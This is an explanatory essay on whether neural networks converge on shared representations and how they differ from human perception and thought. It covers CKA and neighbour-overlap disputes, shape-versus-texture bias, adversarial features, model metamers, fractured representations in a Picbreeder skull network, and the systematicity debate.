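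| Wolf | 4 | dog, cat | 0 | cat, dog | 2 |
| Car | 9 | bus, wolf | 11 | bus, dog | 1 |
| Bus | 11 | car, wolf | 13 | car, dog | 1 |

The lists share 7 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. Even unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. Each item has n − 1 = 4 possible neighbours, and a random list of k = 2 includes any given one of them with probability k/(n − 1), so the chance level is 0.5.

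Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using the size of the similarity between every pair of items. For each network, one tabulates these similarities, then shifts the rows and columns so that each averages zero. CKA measures how closely the entries in the two tables vary together, much as a correlation does, and equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. It is a global measure, unlike neighbour overlap with a small k, which uses only each item's nearest neighbours. Stretching all the long distances in one network without changing their order would leave every list of neighbours the same but could lower CKA.

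### The evidence of 2024

The original evidence is dated, since all the models in it are from 2024 or earlier. Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their success on a varied set of visual tasks, and found that models in the stronger groups represented images more similarly to one another. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models represented as similar. Language models that matched the vision models more closely also scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

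The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The models therefore agreed about sixteen times as often as chance would predict, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. More detailed captions raised the overlap, as expected if terse captions had lowered it.

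### Similarity that comes from size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher on CKA even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the CKA that one should expect after pairing images with captions at random:

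expected CKA = √(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which each layer spreads the items. With 1,024 items, two layers of effective dimension 100 score about 0.10 by chance, and two of dimension 400 score about 0.39. By contrast, the chance level for neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the network.

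The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the best score that arises by chance will tend to be higher for the deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions, search all the layers again for the best match, and repeat this many times. The score that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceed becomes the threshold, and the calibrated score is

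(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues had. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, and that the apparent global convergence came largely from width and depth. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, with a correlation of 0.45 remaining, the global trend became much weaker without clearly vanishing.

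### Structure, distance and the choice of layers

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). They used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. In the table above, the vision model's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The language model's tree links wolf to cat, cat to dog, dog to car and car to bus. The trees share two of their four links, so their overlap is 0.5.

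On 204 model pairs, tree overlap, like neighbour overlap, remained after calibration and generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then required the shared links to have similar lengths. At a lenient setting, where a 10% mismatch in length reduces a shared link's weight by 9%, the neighbour score kept 86% of its value. At a stricter setting, where the same mismatch reduces the weight by 61%, it kept 39%. The tree score fell at nearly the same rate. Some fall is unavoidable because the stricter rule penalises every mismatch more, so it is more telling that the growth with model size also flattened. They infer that networks come to group the same items together, both locally and globally, but match much less in how far apart they place them.

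Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this claim. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so it partly measures local structure. The two shared links in the example, cat to dog and car to bus, are both nearest-neighbour links. In the real models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. The number of other shared links was above chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

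Their paper, from October 2026, also challenges the finding that global convergence disappears. In Gröger and colleagues' method, each shuffled run searches for its own best pair of layers, and for CKA these tend to be the layers with the highest effective dimension. The threshold therefore depends on those layers, even if the best real match lies elsewhere. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, calibration changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.25, turning an increase with size into a decrease.

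Shi and colleagues found something like this in real models when they measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four model families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question. Shuffling is still a sound way to test whether two models are more alike than expected by chance, but that doesn't establish that the calibrated scores of a small model and a large one are comparable.

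The evidence for a global trend is fragile too. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. Huh and colleagues had also trimmed extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trends halfway through the network in the BLOOMZ family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The second reversal shows that even the local trend, which everyone else in this dispute accepts, can depend on trimming.

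### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

All of these studies used small sets of images, mostly the same 1,024, which makes agreement easier. If a set contains only one other car, both models will probably pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 images and captions as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. As the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between the vision model's ten nearest neighbours and the language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model finds a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

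An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. Shi and colleagues add that the drop comes at least partly from a change of scale, because the ten nearest items lie much closer to the query in a large collection than in a small one. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap stayed stable when they raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. But in a collection of a million, that means the nearest 10,000 items, and two models can share those neighbours while differing on which of them are closest.

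The rate of decline depends on which models one compares. In a test by Shi and colleagues with ten neighbours, each doubling of the collection cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and between two vision models by about 14%. The overlap hardly fell between two language models that differed only in their random starting weights, so agreement can survive finer tests. These tests show that a vision model and a language model share broad categories such as cars and dogs but arrange the members of each category differently, which is much less than sharing one model of reality. Koepke and colleagues also report that the gain from stronger language models levels off among recent ones, which counts against the expectation that further scaling will close the gap.

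Network design may also limit convergence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Each network used a different ready-made vision model to process its images. The networks whose vision models were transformers, a design now common for both text and images, mostly became more alike during training. The network that used ResNet, a convolutional vision model, remained different from the others.

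ResNet also gave the worst planning results in most of the environments, so Huh and colleagues could reply that only capable models converge. The maze is harder for them to explain, because the ResNet version succeeded in 76% of trials there, slightly more than three of the transformer versions, and was still the least similar to the reference model. However, the reference was also a transformer version, so the comparison favours the other transformer versions.

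### What similarity leaves undecided

Even perfect agreement between networks would not establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem from Jerry Fodor's philosophy of mind to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also causes it. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse", and a person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. The state also correlates with the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, so correlation can't settle whether it represents the dog, the light or the image.

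Neighbour overlap and CKA compare patterns of correlation, so they have the same gap. Two networks trained on the thin-pen scans might agree on every neighbour because both encode loops, or because both encode ink. In the second case they would have converged on an accident of the training data. Huh and colleagues would expect more varied data to remove such accidents. They may be right, but we could not tell from the similarity score alone whether the accidents were gone.

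Landau and Keren look at what a state does to determine what it represents. One family of theories holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and traditionally says that evolution supplies this function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea says learning can supply it too, so a network's internal states could represent things if they reliably guide the network to success. To find out what these states represent, researchers would have to trace which later parts of the network use them and for what purpose. The interventions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for are a way to do this.

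The objection does not cast doubt on the measured agreement. Landau and Keren also accept a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics of similar data rather than on reality itself. That version still matters for scaling, because it suggests that large networks will tend to share mistakes as well as successes.

### Comparisons with people

Networks could develop similar representations to one another without developing human ones. Huh and colleagues expect them to resemble human ones too, since brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sound. They also suggest that models may converge because developers often set out to imitate human reasoning. If so, convergence towards people would be a result of design, and other kinds of intelligence might still be possible.

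Earlier research found that language models trained only on text place colour words about as far apart as people perceive the colours to be. Huh and colleagues reproduced this result and recovered roughly the same arrangement from how often colours appear together in photographs.

How closely a vision network matches human judgements of similarity between whole scenes depends partly on what it was trained to do. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that networks trained to reproduce a language model's encodings of scenes matched these judgements better than networks trained to sort images into categories. When people judged from images, the networks trained on encodings also matched their judgements better than the language model's own encodings did. There was no such difference when people judged from language. The likely reason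 is that people notice visual detail that captions leave out, and a model trained only on text has no access to it.

The widest recent comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), covers 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones. It reuses published data from experiments on human perception and has four tasks. In two of them, the model picks the odd one out, from three coloured marks in one and three photographs of objects in the other. In the third it names an object from its filled-in silhouette, and in the fourth it counts the groups of coloured points in a chart.

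The silhouettes can be used to compare mistakes as well as scores. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their agreement is 16 points above chance out of a possible 32, and their error consistency is 0.5. Athreya and Malladi computed this for each model against ten people, and used the average consistency between pairs of those people as the human standard.

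Thirty-four of the 45 models named the silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of these reached the human standard of consistency. All four were closed models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median of 78% of the human figure. So most of the models that outperform people on this task do not err on the same silhouettes as people. The four exceptions are evidence against the claim that networks cannot match the human pattern of errors, at least on a task this narrow. However, the sample was only 80 silhouettes, and the closed models may have been trained on the public test data.

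Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Among models that only encode images, those trained on unlabelled images did best on colour, while those trained to match images with captions did best on objects and shape. None of the seven open models that answer questions about images picked the odd object out better than guessing by position. Ten closed models did better at this than any image encoder. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 Nano, the smallest closed model, beat every encoder on both odd-one-out tasks.

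People can keep only about 6 to 12 colour groups apart, but in the counting task no family of models showed a matching drop in accuracy in that range. This is a difference from human perception, but a network that counted twenty groups correctly would differ from people only by lacking this limit.

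## Right answers from features people do not use

A thick seven shows whether a network has learned the ink rule or the loop rule. Since 2018 researchers have built similar tests for networks that recognise photographs, and have found that these networks often identify ordinary objects partly from features that people ignore or cannot see.

### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment is dated, since its four networks are from 2015 or earlier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked people and networks to assign each of 1,280 images to one of 16 categories. (CNNs are convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.) A program made the images by repainting one picture in the style of another, so that shape and texture conflicted, as in a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among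 answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

The study also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised far better than the networks did. That result is harder to interpret than the one from the repainted images, which look more like photographs. A network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because its training included nothing like it.

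Networks probably learn texture because it is enough for the task they are trained on. One network used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to hold the outline of most objects, yet its top five guesses out of 1,000 possible labels included the right one for 70% of ImageNet photographs. To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserved the objects' outlines but made their texture uninformative. The patch network scored only 10% when trained and tested on the repainted photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time on the conflict images, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs.

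By the same five-guess measure, the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs recognised 93% of ordinary photographs but only 16% of repainted ones. The version trained on repainted photographs recognised 83% of the ordinary ones. A network that relies on texture can therefore be expected to fail when surfaces lose their usual look, even if every outline is intact. The network trained on repainted photographs also coped better with most kinds of noise and distortion, though not with blurring.

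### What the conflict images measure

Later studies have cast doubt on the test. Repainting covers both the object and the background with texture, so the texture fills more of the image than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised networks' shape scores, although the shapes were unchanged. Training on repainted photographs raised the scores by about as much. That training may have taught the networks to ignore texture without making them better at recognising shape.

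The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network recognises. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also asked 88 people to name the shapes or the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people's agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. So people may have favoured shape in 2018 partly because they couldn't make out many of the textures.

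Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer images that each show either a shape or a texture. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% for the conflict images. The shapes and textures come from different kinds of object, such as clocks and strawberries, so the gap between 46% and 63% doesn't measure preference alone. But these networks can clearly use shape much more than their results on the conflict images suggested.

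In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time. They weakened texture by smoothing photographs with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted local shape, meaning the edges and parts of an object, by cutting each photograph into 36 squares and shuffling them. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing but only 28% after the shuffling. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

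The two treatments were not equally strong, however. By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. The contrast between 80% and 28% therefore overstates the case against texture. Comparing people with the network on the same shuffled images avoids this problem. People kept 76% of their accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 28%. A more modern training method raised ResNet-50 to 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, reached 65%. Burgert and colleagues found the closest match to people in models trained on images together with text.

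More recent models also use shape more in tests. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 25 vision transformers, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, both from 2025. Many did well on images whose natural surfaces had been replaced with textures, a task that requires using shape. The networks tested in 2018 were much worse than people at naming silhouettes, but most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested in 2026 were better.

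Newer networks do not always favour shape over texture. In a small-scale test from October 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture when the two conflicted. Networks that also received language guidance during training relied markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift after training that imitates how human sight develops. The texture bias seems to result from particular kinds of training, so it is a poor dividing line between deep learning and human cognition.

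### Learning from labels that look wrong

Some features that networks use are invisible to people. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can keep the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the pixels in a photograph of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog, even though a person sees no difference between the original and the altered photograph.

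Many researchers took these failures for accidents, caused for instance by too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pixels carry real information about what is in a picture. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, such as eights and sevens, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if, on average,

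y × f(x) > 0

A feature is robust if its average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. Suppose a feature that detects loops averages 0.8, and the allowed change can lower that by at most 0.1. The average stays at or above 0.7, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels might also average 0.8, but an attacker who changes each of those pixels a little could lower the average by 2, to −1.2, so the feature would point to the wrong digit. This feature is useful but not robust, and ordinary training still rewards a network for using it.

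To test whether photographs contain such features, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. They chose the new class at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other. For example, every cat might become a dog and every dog a frog. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their normal labels.

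| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

With random labels, the features a person can see in an image are almost unrelated to its label, so a network that learned only from those features should score about 10%, the rate expected by chance. With the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible features would call cats dogs and get almost every normal photograph wrong. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from the slight alterations.

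Learning the alterations helped the second network classify normal, unaltered photographs. It would not have helped if the alterations were a quirk of the first network alone, so the alterations that make a cat count as a dog must resemble something in real photographs of dogs. This is the reason to think that these features are real and predictive, and that people do not use them.

A possible objection is that the alterations also carry faint traces of ordinary visible features. A test by Gabriel Goh, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, found that such traces explain a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. They poorly explain the result with the fixed rule, because a faint trace of a dog would have to outweigh a plainly visible cat.

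The theory does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and again got useful accuracy. They also made alterations that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from different random weights. When they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured these images, the network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time after the same changes. The researchers also confirmed an earlier finding that training on these network-specific alterations does not teach a network to recognise normal photographs. Such alterations are bugs, because they exploit defects in one set of weights.

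More varied data corrects the ink rule, but training will keep rewarding a useful but fragile feature, such as a faint pattern that really does go with dogs, however many photographs are added from similar sources. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predict that networks will generalise well to new photographs of the same kind but remain vulnerable to attackers unless training discourages such features. The usual way to discourage them is adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels.

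They also tried to filter the fragile features out of the training images, and reported that ordinary training on the filtered images produced a fairly robust network. That result has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had survived the filtering. They got 2.0% accuracy with ordinary training on the filtered images, against 61.6% with adversarial training, when they tested at one common attack strength.

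### Images that only one network recognises

Adversarial examples depend on a difference that a network detects and people overlook. A network can also miss differences that are obvious to people. One that measured only the amount of ink would treat scattered specks as equivalent to an eight with the same amount of ink. Inputs that look different to people but produce the same activity in a network are called model metamers.

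Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made model metamers for ten vision networks. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced at a chosen layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity there. Every later layer in these networks depends only on that activity, so the network gives both images the same label.

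People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They often recognised those that matched an early layer, but their accuracy was close to chance for those that matched the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with vision networks trained without labels. Training on larger datasets did not prevent it in the five networks where Feather and colleagues tried that. According to a summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable than any other change, but no method closed the gap between human and network recognition.

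Because a network has metamers, we should expect it to give some meaningless images the same label as a photograph. Such images rarely occur by chance, so the finding is weak evidence about how accurate the network is on ordinary photographs. It is stronger evidence about how the network works, because it shows that the network has discarded information people need to recognise the object.

Networks also fail to recognise one another's metamers, so this is not a line between machines and people. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people could not. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to several convolutional networks at once, and people could recognise even those made from late layers, presumably because the quirks of the individual networks had cancelled out. This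 did not work for groups of transformers, so some of the mismatch may come from a shared design rather than from one network's training.

### Fair comparison

Human vision has metamers too. A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and people cannot tell the mixture from pure yellow light, though an instrument can. Any system that recognises things has to discard some differences, but the experiments show that people and networks discard different ones.

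These tests also favor people. Experimenters can read a network's weights and use gradient descent through them to make adversarial examples and model metamers. Nobody can do the same with a brain. If there are images that would fool people as thoroughly, we have no comparable way to find them, so their absence from the literature is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

Viewing conditions also matter. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for 200. The pattern limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system. The networks in the study had no such feedback, so this makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the human results are for brief viewing. Participants answered by clicking on icons, most of which were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues suspect that these made people more likely to choose by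 shape, and used category names instead in their own study.

The way researchers score a network can favour it too. Suppose its first guess for an image of a cat is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If "rabbit" is not a permitted answer, the network gets credit for recognising the cat even though it did not. Kim and colleagues found that limiting the answers in this way raised average accuracy for shapes in the conflict images from 4% to 20%.

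None of these corrections removes the differences, but they make it harder to treat human features as the standard. If a faint pattern distinguishes dogs from cats, a network that uses it has information that people lack. The same was true of the network that identified patients' sex from images of their retinas. Whether relying on such a pattern is a weakness depends on whether it also appears in the images the network is later given.

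### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these cases, the researchers could expose a difference by finding the right input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks for which no such input exists. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking the position of a pixel and outputting its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The two pictures are effectively identical.

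The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and a program made new variants by changing weights and occasionally adding units. The skull emerged without anyone setting out to make one. An early ancestor became symmetrical by chance, a later one looked like a face, and then came the skull. For the second network, the researchers took the same arrangement of layers and units, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

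They say that the second network has a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network encodes one idea several times in unconnected pieces. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect one another. A program that draws two eyes, each 3 units from the centre, could use a single number for the distance, so that changing it to 4 would move both eyes outward. It could also store a separate number for each eye. The picture would be the same, but changing the left eye's number would move only that eye, so the program would be fractured. If that number also helped to set the width of the mouth, the program would be entangled as well.

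Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the picture generally remained a skull. In the other network, every weight they varied produced a meaningless distortion. That network did not encode the skull's two halves as symmetrical in any layer before the last. They also changed all the weights together in random directions, in case the order was spread across many units and single-weight changes had missed it, and the contrast between the networks remained.

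The comparison is between two artificial networks, so it doesn't show a difference between networks and minds. It may not show one between gradient descent and other methods either. In an earlier study, a version of Picbreeder's program had to reach a given picture with no people choosing, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues think that aiming directly at a fixed target may matter more than the method of adjustment. People also chose every ancestor of the skull, and their tendency to like symmetry may account for some of the order.

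### From the skull to large models

The skull experiment cannot show that a fractured network generalises badly, because training covered every possible input and left no new cases. Kumar and colleagues argue instead from the effects of changing weights. Learning something new means changing weights, they argue, so a network will learn more easily if small changes preserve what it has already learned. This is plausible, but gradient descent changes weights in a direction that reduces the error, so a network whose output becomes chaotic under random changes will not necessarily learn slowly. A more direct test would be to train both networks to draw a second, slightly different skull and count the steps each one takes.

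For large models they predict clumsy generalisation where training data is sparse, including at the frontiers of knowledge. A model might add pencils by one method and chickens by another, so improving the first method would not improve the second. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that such fracture is to be expected. Two models can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone edits one of their parts, and training on that data alone gives little reason to prefer the orderly one. This shows how fracture could arise but not how common it is, and Thomas reports no experiments.

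The examples from language models are suggestive but old. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this error. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one.

Fracture would explain these failures, but so would other things. The two replacement tasks are not equally hard, because the words in a sentence, unlike numbers in a list, constrain one another grammatically. The model may also draw apes' hands less well because photographs of them are presumably rarer than photographs of people's hands.

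Kumar and colleagues add that when such an error disappears from a later model, the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage. The skull shows that this is possible, so behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis: failures count as evidence for it, but successes do not count against it. Better evidence has to come from inside the models. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which tracked the board with many narrow rules, some specific to a few squares. They also cite a study which found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. These findings support the idea that large models can be fractured in places, but they do not show how much this impairs the models.

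How closely the skull network resembles a large model also depends on what happens when one network has to learn many related things. A network that draws a single skull gains nothing by encoding symmetry once, because two separate halves fit the target just as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and perhaps eventually trillions. At some point the network might start to encode symmetry once for all of them, which would support those, such as Huh and colleagues, who expect scaling to improve representations. Or it might keep adding separate pieces while its error fell.

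## Structured thought and the argument from systematicity

A network that draws a single skull can store the skull's two halves separately with no loss, but people do not seem to store their thoughts in such isolated pieces. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and it would be very odd if someone could think only the first. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this observation to argue that neural networks either fail to explain human thought or merely implement an older theory of it.

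Systematicity means that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others that combine the same parts. A related property, compositionality, means that complex thoughts or sentences are built from simpler parts that keep their meaning from one combination to the next.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Inference is systematic too: whoever can conclude from the first thought that someone loves Mary can conclude from the second that someone loves John.
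2. This holds for human minds in general, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents the thought as loves(John, Mary), a structure whose parts are symbols for John, Mary and loving. A system that can build this structure has everything it needs to build loves(Mary, John).
4. A neural network need not have such parts. Its pattern of activity for one thought may have nothing in common with its pattern for the other, so it could have the first without the second.
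5. If a network lacks such parts, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If it has them, it implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic theory does the explaining.

The argument allows that a network can behave systematically, since one that implements symbols would. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) give the example of a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A program could store these as a list and make no mistakes, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker of the language should have all four sentences rather than only three. So a network's perfect test score would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn without an explanation of why the network is systematic.

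The third step is weaker than it looks, because someone could also design a symbolic system that isn't systematic, just by adding a rule that "a" may never come second. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but reply that the extra rule makes the system more complicated, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. The argument then depends on a preference for simplicity. If networks also prefer simple rules, as Huh and colleagues think they do, they might be systematic by default too.

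Critics have also questioned the first step. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), common responses to Fodor and Pylyshyn were that people are less systematic than the pair claimed and that specially designed networks can be more systematic.

### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity doesn't come free in a network, and set out to design one that has it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain his proposal, the tensor product representation. (Smolensky is one of the authors.)

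Suppose a network encodes John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). If it encoded a sentence by adding up its words, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would both contain (4, 3), and the network could not tell who loves whom. Smolensky's solution is to give each role a list of numbers too. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the beloved (1, −1). The network then multiplies every number for a person by every number for that person's role:

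- John as lover: 1, 1, 2, 2
- Mary as beloved: 3, −3, 1, −1
- Sum, for "John loves Mary": 4, −2, 3, 1

The same procedure gives 4, 2, 3, −1 for "Mary loves John", so the two sentences now have different representations. (The example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role.) To find the lover in the first sentence, we multiply each pair of numbers by the lover's role, entry by entry, then add the results and divide by 2. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the pair 1, 2 represents John.

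None of the four numbers in the sum stands for John alone, but the network can recover John's representation by multiplying and adding, which its units already do. It can also encode "Mary loves John" without learning anything new. So this kind of network does explain systematicity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that Smolensky has implemented a symbolic system, which is the second horn of their dilemma. Smolensky thought that real networks approximate symbolic systems and match them exactly only in the limit, so a purely symbolic theory would get some of a network's behaviour wrong. Deciding between these positions would require looking inside networks that nobody had designed to use tensor products, and in 1990 none of them was good enough at language to be worth examining.

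### Copying numbers that end in 0

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the worry to training. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) restates the main thesis of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, that human minds can learn relationships between variables, such as x = y + 2, which holds for any value of y. A network that learns to copy binary numbers illustrates the difficulty he saw.

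Suppose each number has four digits, and the network has one input and one output unit for each digit. All eight training numbers end in 0, and the correct output for each is the number itself. The test input is 1111. People who see pairs such as 1010 → 1010 and 0110 → 0110 infer that the task is to copy, so they answer 1111, but the network answers 1110.

To see why, consider the last output unit in a network with no hidden layers. Suppose its four weights start at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. For 1010 its score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The score should be 0, so the squared error is 0.36. The slope of the error for each weight is

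2 × score × input digit

which is 1.2 for the first and third weights and zero for the other two. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the weights as follows.

| Weight from | At the start | After one step on 1010 | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.2 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| Second digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| Third digit | 0.4 | 0.28 | about 0 |
| Fourth digit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

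The fourth weight's input digit is 0 in every training example, so its slope is always zero and the weight never changes. Given 1111, the last unit outputs about 0.3, which is closer to 0 than to 1. A starting weight above 0.5 would give the right answer, but only by luck. The other three output units have learned to copy their digits by changing their own weights, which doesn't help the last unit.

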